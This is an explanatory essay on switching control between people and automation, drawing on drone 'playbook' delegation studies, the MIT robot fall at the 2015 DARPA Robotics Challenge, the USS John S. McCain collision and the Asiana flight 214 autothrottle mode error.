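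In the third experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues compared eight interfaces, which differed in how detailed the operator's commands were and in whether a play could direct one robot or several. Participants controlling four robots did better with flexible interfaces than with restricted ones, but this advantage disappeared with eight robots. Perhaps participants watching eight robots had no time to consider how best to command each one. *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research in which drone operators struggled to process information from three or more separate sources. If lack of time is the explanation, adaptable automation loses its advantage under heavy workload, which is where the argument for adaptive automation is strongest.

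Freedy and colleagues state that the benefit of adaptive over fixed automation is well documented, and cite the RoboFlag experiments. But participants in those experiments chose between manual and automatic control themselves, so the results support flexible control but do not show that a system should do the switching. Parasuraman and colleagues describe their own findings as initial evidence.

### When no play fits

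Designers write plays for situations they expect. Shaw, Miller and colleagues (2010, 2011) studied *non-optimal play environments*, in which an operator needs the drones to do something the available plays do not provide. Their taxonomy includes situations for which no play exists and situations in which the existing plays fit poorly.

It is probably harder to recognise that a play fits poorly than that no play exists. Suppose an operator has to follow a boat down a river, and the playbook has no play for boats. An operator who looks for one discovers the problem at once. But the playbook may have a play for following a road, and a road runs beside the river. If the operator calls that play, the drone flies smoothly along the road while the boat turns into a side channel, and the display looks normal except that the boat is no longer in the picture.

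The researchers feared that plays would make such situations worse, because they could delay an operator's switch to steering by hand. Operators might become complacent, expect a play for every event, lose practice at manual control, or accept a play because the system offers it.

Participants controlled three simulated drones at up to three levels of delegation, ranging from manual control to high-level plays. During the task, an event occurred that no available play fitted. Participants responded to it fastest when they had the highest-level plays and could also revert to manual control.

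Participants with the highest-level plays were not the slowest, which counts against the simple prediction that people who delegate more become complacent, watch less and therefore react later. A likely reason is that manual control also takes attention. In an invented example, an operator steering three drones by hand takes 12 seconds to notice a problem with one of them and 4 seconds to respond. An operator whose plays are flying all three notices after 6 seconds and takes 5 seconds to respond, because they first have to interrupt the play. The second operator is 5 seconds faster overall, and remains faster unless complacency delays noticing by more than 5 seconds.

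Complacency may have little effect in a short experiment, because participants have only an hour or two to develop it and expect something to happen. An operator who meets one unsuitable play in a year of routine flights may be much slower to suspect it. Manual skills can also fade with long use of the system, so operators could take longer to respond as well as to notice the problem. A slow or wrong response in a simulator hurts nobody, so the experiment cannot show how operators behave when a mistake could kill someone. The finding is good evidence that high-level plays need not slow people down, but weak evidence about rare events, long use or errors with serious consequences.

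It also depends on operators having a manual option. An operator who has only plays cannot do much about an event that none of them covers, even if they notice it early. The result therefore does not support removing manual control, even if the plays are very good.

Fern and colleagues tested plays with pairs of operators who shared up to five simulated drones. Each pair had four tasks, in order of priority: dealing with high-value targets, tracking military vehicles, marking civilian ones and answering chat messages. They worked with plays, with tools for managing the drones' cameras, or with neither. Pairs had the highest overall score when they used plays, under a formula that gave more weight to the more important tasks. The researchers had expected the value of plays to depend on how well the available plays suited each task, so plays might not have scored highest with a different set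 of tasks. The study had only six pairs, all men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week and had no military or flying experience. People with that much gaming practice may find it unusually easy to switch between several drones.

### Acting unless the operator objects

A play starts when an operator calls it, whereas under *management by exception* the automation starts an action by itself and the operator steps in only to stop it. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. Each participant managed four simulated drones, which had to destroy a set of targets within a limited time. The researchers compared four levels of automated support, the highest being management by exception, and varied how often participants had to change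 their plans.

Management by exception gave the best performance on several measures, but it also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target by mistake. Judged only on speed or overall score, it could have seemed the best choice despite producing more of the worst errors. The results of the experiment with three drones call for the same caution, because a fast response to a play that does not fit may still be wrong.

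Miller's work on delegation helps explain the difference by distinguishing seven levels of authority, from full to none. At the "override" level, the machine proceeds unless the supervisor intervenes, while at the "approval" level it must wait for permission. In most versions of Playbook, the planning program submitted its plan for approval, sometimes while already carrying it out. The supervisor can also set different levels for different parts of a play. For example, a drone could have full authority over its route to a target but need approval before take-off.

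Approval and override differ most when the operator does nothing. Suppose the automation proposes 200 strikes, of which 2 per cent are wrong, and the operator has time to examine 140 and judges them all correctly. Of the 60 unexamined strikes, on average 58.8 are right and 1.2 are wrong. None of the 60 takes place if the drones need approval, but all of them do if the drones act unless the operator objects. Override is then better unless one wrong strike is worse than losing 49 correct ones. Most people would consider destroying a friendly target at least that bad. For a task such as photographing empty roads, the same calculation favours override.

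The calculation assumes that operators examine what they approve. An overloaded operator may press the button without looking, and approval then offers little more protection than override. The permission modes of AI coding agents have the same problem. Miller acknowledges that with override, the supervisor may not intervene in time, and that a sudden intervention can itself make the system unstable.

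Reducing the automation's authority and giving the operator more information instead does not always help. In the MIT experiment, operators performed worst with a "collaborative" level of support, which predicted periods of overload and suggested ways to relieve them. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to the display of the predicted schedule. Participants tried to perfect the schedule for all four drones at once, when they should have dealt with the next few minutes, and this overwhelmed them. Most of the drones' waiting time occurred because operators were unaware of what was happening. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that there is a clear limit to how many vehicles one person can supervise, because somebody still has to follow events.

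### What a short instruction leaves out

A play can also go wrong even when it suits the event and the machine carries it out correctly. By 2014, Miller thought his earlier account of delegation was somewhat too optimistic, because he had paid too little attention to what the supervisor leaves unsaid.

People can give short instructions because listeners interpret them against shared rules, priorities, conventions and expectations, which Miller calls the *backplane*. A football captain who calls a Hail Mary does not have to tell his players not to shoot the other team, even though shooting them might help the pass succeed. The backplane also guides people when a plan breaks down. A quarterback who cannot throw the pass may run with the ball instead, because he knows the purpose was to gain ground.

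A drone has only the parts of this background that engineers have built into it. Many drones return to a set point if they lose their control signal, and issue an alert when they reach "bingo" fuel, the level at which an aircraft has to turn back. Miller suggests linking such rules to the plays, so that the system would warn an operator before starting a play that would use too much fuel. He compares this to a subordinate who points out that he can carry out an order but may not come back. He concedes that encoding complete and consistent background knowledge is as hard as giving machines common sense.

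Suppose an operator calls Overfly to photograph a house. A team of soldiers is hiding in a wood nearby, and the shortest route to the house crosses the wood. A human pilot who knew about the soldiers would go round without being told, because an aircraft overhead might give them away. The drone takes the shortest route. Overfly was the right play, and the drone performed a valid version of it. The planning program reported no problem because the route was within range and broke no instruction. The operator had wrongly assumed that the drone would avoid the soldiers, when nothing in its instructions required it to.

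The operator could have prevented this by telling the drone to avoid the wood, but only if they had realised that it needed the instruction. An assumption is easy to overlook because other people share it. The operator cannot solve the problem by spelling everything out either. As Miller observes, an instruction that covers every contingency is a program, and whoever writes it has to foresee everything that might happen. Calling a play saves time because the operator does not have to do this.

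Manual control is also less useful here than in the experiment with three drones, where an event made it clear that the plays were inadequate. In the example of the wood, the first visible sign of trouble may be the enemy's reaction, and by then it is too late to steer the drone away.

Adding more background rules reduces the number of such surprises, but each rule is another routine that can run in the wrong situation. For example, a rule that sends a drone back to a set point whenever it loses its signal is usually safe. But if enemy troops have captured that point since the operator chose it, the drone will fly to them, and the operator cannot call it back without a signal.

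## Errors in switching: a humanoid robot and the destroyer John S. McCain

Drone operators did best when they could switch freely between plays and manual control. But each switch is a procedure, and people can forget a step or carry it out at the wrong console. In 2015 a humanoid robot fell out of a car because its team had started one routine without ending another. In 2017 the crew of the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain moved the steering to a different console without realising it, and ten sailors died in the collision that followed.

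### A foot still on the accelerator

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in June 2015. The Fukushima nuclear accident was one of the disasters that prompted the contest. Each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle to a mock disaster site, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall and climb stairs, among other tasks, while operators supervised it from a distance. If a robot fell, its team could stand it up again for a ten-minute penalty.

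MIT's team used Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. Engadget's *Team MIT's robot lost the DARPA challenge but won over the crowd* (2015) reports that the robot drove up to the building and sat motionless for many minutes. When it turned to get out, it shook for several seconds and fell on its face. The fall broke its right arm, which the team had planned to use for every task.

In Retro Report's *Teaching Robots to do Easy Stuff is Still Hard*, a team member says the team forgot to turn off one of about a hundred processes running on the robot, and calls this "just a user error". On its page about the contest, MIT instead blames a "human programming error" and identifies the process as the foot throttle controller, which worked the accelerator. The controller was presumably still moving the foot when the robot needed it for balance.

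The accounts agree about what happened and differ only in what they call it. Both labels may be right. If ending the throttle process was a manual step, an operator could forget it, but it was manual only because nobody had programmed the robot to do it at the end of the drive. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, attributes MIT's trouble that day to operator error, which fits the team member's version better. The labels suggest different remedies. A checklist would help an operator remember the step, while software that prevented the exit routine from starting with the throttle on would make remembering unnecessary.

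MIT's robot had a defence against falling that let it take a recovery step or brace itself against nearby surfaces. According to Atkeson and colleagues, the team disabled this defence for the exit from the car because the robot could not estimate its position relative to the car accurately enough to plan a reliable recovery. The defence was therefore off during one of the riskiest changes of routine on the course. On the second day, a software bug made the robot fall during a later task, but this time the bracing routine ran and the robot went down gently.

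The forgotten step had surprisingly little effect on MIT's result in the contest. The operators adapted the remaining tasks to the left arm, skipped the drill, and finished the first run with 7 of 8 points in 50 minutes. In a real disaster, the run would probably have ended beside the car, because nobody could have walked in to lift the robot.

### How operators chose among the robots' skills

Other teams made similar errors. For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams to report on their own runs. All of the top six teams had made major operator errors that led to a fall, a restart, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues think hurrying hurt the operators' performance more than the robots', because no robot moved fast enough for its speed to make it lose its balance.

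Members of a competing team, WPI-CMU (Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University), collected these voluntary reports. Their team had deliberately gone slowly, so their conclusion about haste also favours their own strategy. Still, a team has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes, so the errors are probably real.

Across teams, operators wanted to control a robot at five levels and to switch between them quickly:

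- the speed or position of individual joints
- the speed or position of a hand or foot in space
- a target, such as a grasp or a foothold
- the settings of a task, such as its speed
- a whole task, or a part of one

WPI-CMU used several of these in the valve task. The operator sent the robot to the area of the valve and drew a line across the valve in a camera image. The software then located the valve precisely, and the robot turned it. For the contest's surprise tasks, operators moved the robot directly and gave it simple grasping commands.

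Choosing a skill was seldom difficult, because the teams knew most of the course in advance and most robots stored only one plan for each task. More often, the chosen skill did not quite fit the situation. The team from KAIST, a Korean university, had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another robot fell as it came off the rough terrain because its estimate of the ground's height was off by 4 centimetres. These were small-scale cases of misapplied routines, and an operator watching through a camera could hardly have seen the mismatch beforehand.

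By its own account, WPI-CMU made one poor choice of skill. For the drill, it relied on a two-handed method, which was more reliable than one-handed methods when both of the robot's electric forearms worked. The team had compared the methods under that condition, but both forearms rarely worked at the same time. Suppose the two-handed method succeeds 90 per cent of the time with two working forearms and never with one, while a one-handed method succeeds 60 per cent of the time in either case. The two-handed method is then better only if both forearms work more than two-thirds of the time.

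Robots of that generation needed much of this guidance. Atkeson and colleagues imagine an operator telling a robot to "turn valve 204 counterclockwise", after which the robot finds the valve on a map and picks a plan from a library. They report that no robot in the contest worked at this level. A robot that did would spare its operator several choices, but it would still have to end one skill before starting the next, and the operator would have fewer chances to notice if it didn't.

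### Stopping before choosing

WPI-CMU attempted every task on both days without a fall or a restart. Part of the reason was a safeguard that stopped the robot when it was about to push itself over. It used a quantity called the *capture point*, roughly the place on the ground where a moving robot would have to put its weight in order to come to rest. The team added a correction for outside forces:

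corrected capture point = position + speed × √(height ÷ *g*) + force correction

Position and speed are the horizontal position and speed of the robot's centre of mass. Height is the distance from the ground to the centre of mass, and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. For a steady push, the force correction is force × height ÷ weight.

Suppose a robot has a mass of 150 kilograms, and its centre of mass is 1 metre up, directly above the middle of its feet. It is drifting backwards at 0.1 metres per second, which puts the ordinary capture point about 3 centimetres behind the middle. A drill jammed in the wall is also pushing it back with a force of 100 newtons. Accounting for that force moves the capture point back nearly 7 centimetres more, to about 10 centimetres behind the middle. If the safe region ends at 8 centimetres, the ordinary capture point triggers no warning, even though the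 corrected one is outside the region.

When the point left the safe region, the software cancelled every arm movement in progress and held the robot in its pose, while the balance controller kept running. The operator could then work out what had gone wrong. During the second run, the right forearm failed as the robot began to cut, wedging the drill into the wall and pushing the robot backwards. The software froze the robot in time, and the operator recovered it manually. In the rehearsal, the cage around the robot's head caught on a door frame, and the walking controller kept both feet on the ground until the operator could intervene.

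The safeguard stopped the old routine and gave the operator time before a new one started. It did this without identifying the faulty routine or choosing a better one. This was possible because standing still was usually safe and the team had chosen a slow gait, with four seconds to a step, that allowed a pause at any point. Sometimes the operators noticed a problem themselves. On the first day, they saw the robot put a foot down across two concrete blocks, stopped it and planned its way out.

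IHMC, a Florida research institute whose team also used Atlas, warned its operators earlier. A beep began when the capture point was about 2 centimetres off and became more frequent as the error grew. At 4 centimetres, the arms stopped automatically. IHMC reported that operators no longer had to check each movement three times for collisions. It also found that its robot walked faster and fell less often when operators were less afraid of a fall. However, the comparison was informal, and the robot still fell twice on the first day.

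A balance alarm cannot detect every misapplied routine, because a robot may stand steadily while turning the wrong valve. WPI-CMU also switched off its fall detection for the exit from the car, for much the same reasons as MIT, and would have relied on the operator instead.

Atkeson and colleagues concluded that the best interface might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "STOP" button. The bridge of the *John S. McCain* had a large red button too, and pressing it would probably have saved the ship.

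### The steering that the crew thought they had lost

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the *McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait. One sailor at the helm was controlling both the steering and the engines. The captain thought this was too much for one person in heavy traffic, so he ordered a second sailor to take over the engines at the *lee helm*, a console beside the helm. The first sailor was supposed to keep steering from the helm.

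Professional Mariner, drawing on the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the main events:

- **About 05:20.** The crew moved control of the port (left) throttle to the lee helm. Control of the starboard throttle remained at the helm.
- **05:20:39.** Control of the steering also moved to the lee helm. The rudders went from 3 degrees starboard to 0, and the ship began to turn to port.
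- **The next two minutes.** The crew believed that the steering had failed, and reduced speed. The port engine slowed to 44 revolutions per minute while the starboard engine stayed at 87, which tightened the turn.
- **From 05:23.** Over 26 seconds, control of the steering went back and forth between the bridge and an emergency console at the stern. The stern console briefly put the rudders hard to port.
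- **05:24.** The tanker hit the destroyer. The bridge had turned the rudders to starboard less than a minute before.

The steering worked throughout. The helmsman's controls had no effect because the lee helm was in charge of the rudders, and the sailor there did not know it. By then the crew were wrong about several things at once:

| | What the crew believed | What was the case |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | It had failed | It worked, from the lee helm |
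| Steering mode | Backup manual | Computer-assisted manual |
| Throttles | Both engines were slowing | Only the port engine was slowing |
| Red override button | It would send steering to the stern | It would return steering to the helm |

The steering mode explains how the transfer could happen unnoticed. In *backup manual*, any station could take the steering without action by the station that had it. According to the Navy's report, quoted in Paradies (2017), "the offer of control existed at all the other control stations". In *computer-assisted manual*, people at two stations had to act to transfer the steering. Written guidance called for computer-assisted manual, but according to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, the captain preferred backup manual because he believed it connected the console more directly with the steering. Other captains had told him they preferred it too. Backup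 manual was meant for use when equipment fails, and by choosing it they gave up a protection against human error.

Somebody on the bridge then made what was probably a slip. The Board concluded that a sailor who was transferring control of thrust also transferred control of steering, most likely by acting at the lee helm alone. It remains unclear who did this. The sailor at the lee helm and the petty officer helping him both said they had been transferring thrust, and both may have been sincere about what they intended.

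### Why nobody took the steering back

The first step in the emergency procedure for lost steering was to press the red button. According to the Board's findings, which PassageMaker reprints, pressing it would have restored control and likely avoided the collision. Soule reports that the helmsman did not press it because he thought it would send the steering to the stern. The officer in charge of the watch told him to skip that step because she believed the system was already in backup manual. The system had been in that mode until 05:20:39, when the transfer also changed the mode. She made a mode error, which led her to skip the one step in the procedure that would have corrected the original slip.

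The order to slow down was a sensible response to a steering failure, but it relied on the throttles moving together. The crew had not *ganged* them, or linked them so that one command moves both. Because of this half-completed transfer, the sailor at the lee helm slowed only one engine, which added to the turn. Investigators who visited a similar destroyer could see displays of engine speed from almost anywhere on the bridge, yet nobody on the *McCain* noticed the difference in engine speed for over a minute.

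Further transfers made things worse. The Diplomat (2017) counts five shifts of steering in two minutes among the wheel, the digital helm beside it and the stern console. At each shift the rudders moved to the angle set at the new console. Sailors were supposed to match their console to the ordered angle first, but did not. Later accounts differ on where the crew regained control. The Navy's report, as Paradies quotes it, says it was at the stern, whereas Professional Mariner credits the bridge.

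The tanker's crew also had a choice between automatic and manual control. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, notes that the tanker was on autopilot, although its company's rules required manual steering in the strait. As the destroyer drew closer, a sailor moved towards the steering console in case the master ordered the change to manual, which would have let the tanker turn sooner. But the master expected the destroyer to pass safely ahead, and the Board found that he could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time, so the autopilot probably made little difference.

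### Design, training and oversight

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* identifies the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor. The Board also found that the design of the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely, but it did not include that design in its statement of probable cause. Riviera's headline, *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*, therefore goes further than the Board did.

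There is strong evidence that training was inadequate. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to move steering from one bridge station to another, and sailors could qualify for the watch without showing that they could do it. The sailor at the lee helm and the petty officer beside him were on loan from the *Antietam*, a ship with a different control system. The captain had signed the petty officer's qualification on the day he arrived. Even the senior officer responsible for training standards on the bridge equipment did not understand the transfer procedure. Lack of sleep made this worse. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the sailor at the lee helm said he had not slept at all that night.

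In 2019 the Navy said it would start replacing the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones in 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*. Two levers side by side would make a mismatch between the throttles easier to see and feel, but a sailor at one console could still take the steering from another console, which is how the confusion began.

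### What a safe switch requires

The two failures suggest four conditions for a safe change of control:

1. The old routine has stopped.
2. The new controller starts from the present settings.
3. Exactly one person or machine controls each function.
4. Everyone involved knows who or what that is.

MIT's robot failed the first condition. Software can enforce that condition by linking the end of one routine to the start of the next, though only for changes the programmers foresaw.

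Engineers who design controllers are familiar with the second condition. WPI-CMU found that its robot's commands jumped whenever a foot or hand gained or lost contact with something, and that these jumps could make the robot oscillate. The team made these changes gradual, an approach that Atkeson and colleagues summarise as "Blend, don't switch". Matching the consoles before transferring steering control between them would have served the same purpose on the *McCain*.

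The *McCain*'s crew lost track of what the Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* calls "who had control of what". A sailor can test for control by turning the wheel slightly and watching the rudder indicator. This test would not have been enough, because the helmsman already knew that the ship was not responding to him and needed to know that it was responding to somebody else. A display at each station could show which console has the steering, but it would help only if tired people looked at it and understood it.

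Requiring both stations to agree to a transfer is a stronger protection if the second person checks each request. Suppose a sailor selects the wrong function in 1 of every 200 transfers. A colleague who catches three-quarters of these errors reduces the rate to 1 in 800, but one who accepts every request out of habit doesn't reduce it at all.

Agreement also takes time, and sometimes nobody is available to agree. In the robot contest, a tracked robot called CHIMP lost contact with its operators while driving and crashed the car. Neither the operators nor the robot controlled the car until contact returned. Atkeson and colleagues point out that the team could easily have programmed CHIMP to stop by itself. On a ship, an emergency override button solves the same problem by letting one station take control without waiting for another, but only if the crew know what the button does.

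WPI-CMU's robot stopped before switching, but a destroyer travelling at 18 knots with other ships close by cannot. Its crew have to transfer control while the ship is moving, so the timing matters more. The Board found that changing the controls so near other vessels had increased the risk of an accident. The captain could have divided the helmsman's work before the ship entered the strait, when the same three minutes of confusion would probably only have taken it off course.

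## Asiana flight 214: an autopilot mode that did not fit the approach

Steering on the *McCain* moved to another console because somebody used a control made for moving it, but an airliner can also change mode as a side effect of something the pilot does for a different reason. On 6 July 2013, on the approach to San Francisco, the pilot of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 pulled back the thrust levers to stop an unwanted climb. This ended automatic control of the aircraft's speed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The aircraft kept slowing and hit a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

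### A high approach

The pilot flying was an experienced captain in training on the 777. An instructor on his first flight in that role sat beside him, and a first officer watched from behind. The weather was clear, but the runway's glideslope, a radio signal that marks the correct descent path, was out of service. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the investigation, notes that this was the trainee's first visual approach without a glideslope outside a simulator. He told investigators that it was "very stressful, very difficult", according to Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle* (2013).

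Albright's *Case study Asiana Airlines 214* reprints the timeline from the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). At 11:23:17 the aircraft was 14 nautical miles from the runway and close to the right path. A controller told the crew to slow to 180 knots and keep that speed until 5 miles out.

The autopilot was in *flight level change*, a mode that takes the aircraft to a selected altitude. During a descent in this mode, the engines idle and the autopilot holds the selected speed by raising or lowering the nose. The trainee wanted to slow down and keep descending, but when he selected a lower speed, the autopilot raised the nose and the descent slowed from about 900 feet a minute to 300.

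At 11:23:57 the trainee changed to a mode that holds a chosen rate of descent and set 1,000 feet a minute, which was too slow to regain the path. A minute later the instructor remarked, "this seems a little high". The trainee increased the rate to 1,500 but returned it to 1,000 at 11:25:31, when the aircraft was at 2,600 feet with 6.3 miles to go. By the pilots' rule of thumb of 300 feet per mile, it should have been at about 1,900 feet. At 5 miles it was still 400 feet too high and at 174 knots, so the trainee had to lose height and speed together.

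He also set the altitude window to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if the crew abandoned the landing. This was a normal precaution, but it meant that the flight level change mode would now make the aircraft climb.

### The last 85 seconds

| Time | What the pilots intended | What the system did | What the displays showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:26 | The trainee selected flight level change, apparently to descend faster | Began to climb towards 3,000 feet, raising the nose and adding thrust | The new modes, and guidance to raise the nose |
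| 11:26:29 to 11:26:33 | To stop the climb, he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | The autothrottle, which moves the levers, changed to "hold" and stopped moving them | "HOLD", with a green box around it for ten seconds |
| 11:26:38 | To slow to 137 knots for landing | Left the levers at idle | 137 selected, with an actual speed of about 165 |
| 11:26:43 | To turn off the *flight director*, which displays steering guidance | Turned off the trainee's but not the instructor's | "HOLD" remained on both pilots' displays |
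| 11:27:15 | To land at 137 knots | Left the levers at idle as the speed fell through 137 | The correct speed, but engines at 24 per cent and too fast a descent |
| 11:27:31 | To avoid sinking below the path, by raising the nose | Left the levers at idle as the speed fell to 122 | Low airspeed, and four red lights beside the runway, meaning far too low |
| 11:27:39 | To continue the landing | Sounded a low-speed alert at 114 knots and 124 feet | A caution light |
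| 11:27:43 | The instructor pushed the levers forward | The engines began to speed up | Low airspeed |

The aircraft hit the seawall at 11:27:50. The investigators inferred the intention in the first row, because the trainee remembered considering flight level change but did not remember whether he had pressed the button.

For the first 42 seconds after the autothrottle changed to hold, idle thrust slowed the aircraft from about 165 knots towards 137, as the pilots wanted. The lack of speed control began to matter only after that, about half a minute after the green box had disappeared. The aircraft then lost 23 knots in 24 seconds. The trainee made this worse by raising the nose without adding thrust. He recalled thinking that he would fail the flight and be embarrassed if he let the runway lights turn all red.

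### Why nothing was holding the speed

An airliner can hold its speed by changing thrust or by changing the angle of its nose. The flight level change mode uses the nose. When the trainee disconnected the autopilot, controlling the speed became his job, but he thought the autothrottle was doing it. As a result, neither a pilot nor a machine was controlling the 777's speed, whereas on the *McCain* the steering was controlled from the wrong console.

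The 777 has automatic speed protection. According to Informa Markets, if a pilot has disconnected the autothrottle with the switch on the levers, it will "wake up" and add thrust if the aircraft gets too slow. But Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* reports that it does not "wake up" from hold. A pilot who overrides the autothrottle by hand in flight level change therefore loses a protection they would have kept by switching it off.

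Cox, an NTSB investigator, explains that Boeing created hold to give pilots more control and flexibility. In older models, a pilot who wanted to adjust the thrust for a moment had to disengage the autothrottle first. Once in hold, the 777's autothrottle stays there until one of these things happens:

- The aircraft reaches the selected altitude. Flight 214 was descending away from 3,000 feet.
- A pilot selects a new autopilot or autothrottle mode.
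- A pilot turns off the autothrottle's arming switches.
- A pilot pushes the thrust past its limit.
- The autopilot and both flight directors are off.

The crew came close to meeting the last condition. On visual approaches, Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning both flight directors off and then turning the instructor's back on. The trainee and the instructor said they had done this, but the flight data show that the instructor's stayed on. If it had gone off, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling speed and held 137 knots. The practice could therefore have prevented the crash, although Boeing's manuals did not mention this effect and pilots had no obvious reason to connect the practice with speed.

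The word "HOLD" was not a clear warning either. The autothrottle had also been in hold five minutes earlier, when the autopilot was safely controlling the speed by raising or lowering the nose, and the same word appeared again when the autopilot was off.

### Indirect mode changes and automation surprises

An *indirect mode change* is a change of mode that happens without a direct command. It may follow from another input, from reaching a target such as an altitude, or from a limit that protects the aircraft. The trainee directly commanded the autopilot to enter flight level change, which also changed the autothrottle's mode. When he pulled the thrust levers back to reduce thrust, the autothrottle also changed to hold mode.

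Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, define an *automation surprise* as a situation in which the automation surprises the crew by what it does or fails to do. They find the risk greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews usually discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. On flight 214 the instructor first suspected the autothrottle when he saw 120 knots on the airspeed display, at about 200 feet and with about 18 seconds left.

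Indirect mode changes make mode errors harder to avoid, because a crew that knows the current mode can be wrong a moment later without having touched the mode controls. The crew has to predict these changes or keep checking the display for them.

### What pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods (1993) had found evidence of such difficulties two decades before the crash. For *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, they sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent that there were modes and features they did not understand. Among pilots who had previously flown with a similarly computerised cockpit, 11 per cent reported modes they did not understand, compared with 54 per cent of those who had not.

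The pilots also described incidents, 28 of which involved mode changes they had not commanded. In the most common kind, a pilot had set a rate of climb or descent that took the speed outside its permitted range, and the autopilot switched to a mode that protected the speed. This could dramatically change the rate of climb or descent. Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to do so, so the reports are better evidence that these problems occur than of how often they do.

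Sarter and Woods then observed ten crews in 15 training sessions as they learned to fly the 737-300. Trouble with basic operations mostly disappeared after the early sessions, but gaps in the pilots' understanding of how the parts of the system worked together lasted until the end. For example, a pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle did during take-off but be unable to say what it would do if the crew abandoned the take-off. Many pilots seemed to have learned procedures without knowing why they worked.

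For their third study, Sarter and Woods built the problems into a simulated flight. Twenty experienced pilots flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a trainer without motion or an outside view. They changed routes, flew holding patterns and set up an instrument approach. They also had to rejoin a planned route after air traffic control had sent them off it, which required knowing when the navigation mode would engage. During quiet phases, an observer asked them what the system would do in other circumstances. Sarter and Woods found that the pilots could "make the system work" in standard situations, but that weaknesses in their understanding could affect them in urgent, unusual ones.

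The trainee on flight 214 did not fully understand the autothrottle. He told investigators that it would always maintain the selected speed while it was on, and that if a pilot moved the levers by hand, it would take over again when he let go. He also expected it to add thrust at minimum speed, as the Airbus he had flown before would have done. He admitted that he was not confident in his understanding and needed to study more.

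Investigators asked four of his colleagues, all Asiana instructors, about a similar sequence of actions. Two correctly predicted hold, and one did not know. The fourth, who was asked about a case with the autopilot left on, thought the levers would advance when the pilot released them. A contractor who had taught Boeing 777 pilots in the simulator since 2006 said he did not learn until 2012 that hold gave no protection against low speed.

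### Comparing the machine with the user's model

Asaf Degani, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, developed a method for finding such gaps before they cause an accident. An analyst lists the machine's states and the events that move it from one to another, then does the same for the user's model of the machine. The analyst starts both from the same point, applies the same events to each, and looks for places where the machine does something the user's model does not predict.

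In a simplified version of Degani's cruise control example, a driver believes that cruise control is either on or off, and that pressing either pedal turns it off. The brake does turn it off, but the accelerator only overrides it.

| What the driver does | State of the cruise control | What the driver believes |
|---|---|---|
| Sets it at 110 km/h | Holding 110 | On |
| Presses the accelerator to overtake | Overridden, ready to resume | Off |
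| Releases the accelerator | Holding 110 | Off |

In the second row the driver is already wrong about whether cruise control is engaged, but the car responds to the accelerator as expected. The error shows only after the third row, when the car slows to 110 and stays there instead of slowing further. This could be dangerous if the driver has already turned on to an exit road. The analysis suggests adding a light to show that cruise control is still engaged, or having the accelerator cancel it as the brake does.

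The trainee thought that he could override the autothrottle and that it would resume when he let go, as cruise control does. In flight level change mode, however, overriding it put it into another state, hold, which his mental model did not include. As with the overtaking driver, the machine behaved as he expected only for a while.

The method can find a mismatch before anyone makes an error, and a computer can run the search when the machine has many states. However, the method is only as good as its description of the user's model, and Asiana's instructors did not all have the same model. It also does not predict how often a mismatch will occur or how much harm it will do.

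### The dispute over cause

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* gives the probable cause as the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the trainee's unintentional deactivation of automatic speed control, the crew's inadequate monitoring of speed, and their delay in abandoning the landing. The Board listed the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately, making a mode error more likely. The other contributing factors were fatigue, poor communication, the trainee's lack of training in visual approaches, and the instructor's inadequate supervision.

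Boeing rejected the finding about its design, according to AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*. Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed and to abandon the landing. But according to KQED, the airline argued that the pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so even after a pilot put it in hold.

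Board member Robert Sumwalt argued in a partly dissenting statement that the trainee's expectation had created the conditions for the crash. He thought this misunderstanding was fairly common. One of Asiana's ground instructors had three times seen an autothrottle fail to maintain speed and had described this as an "anomaly", although Boeing had designed the autothrottle to work that way. In 2010 a test pilot for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was alarmed when the same thing happened in a Boeing 787, even though he had 500 hours in the 777, whose autothrottle works in essentially the same way.

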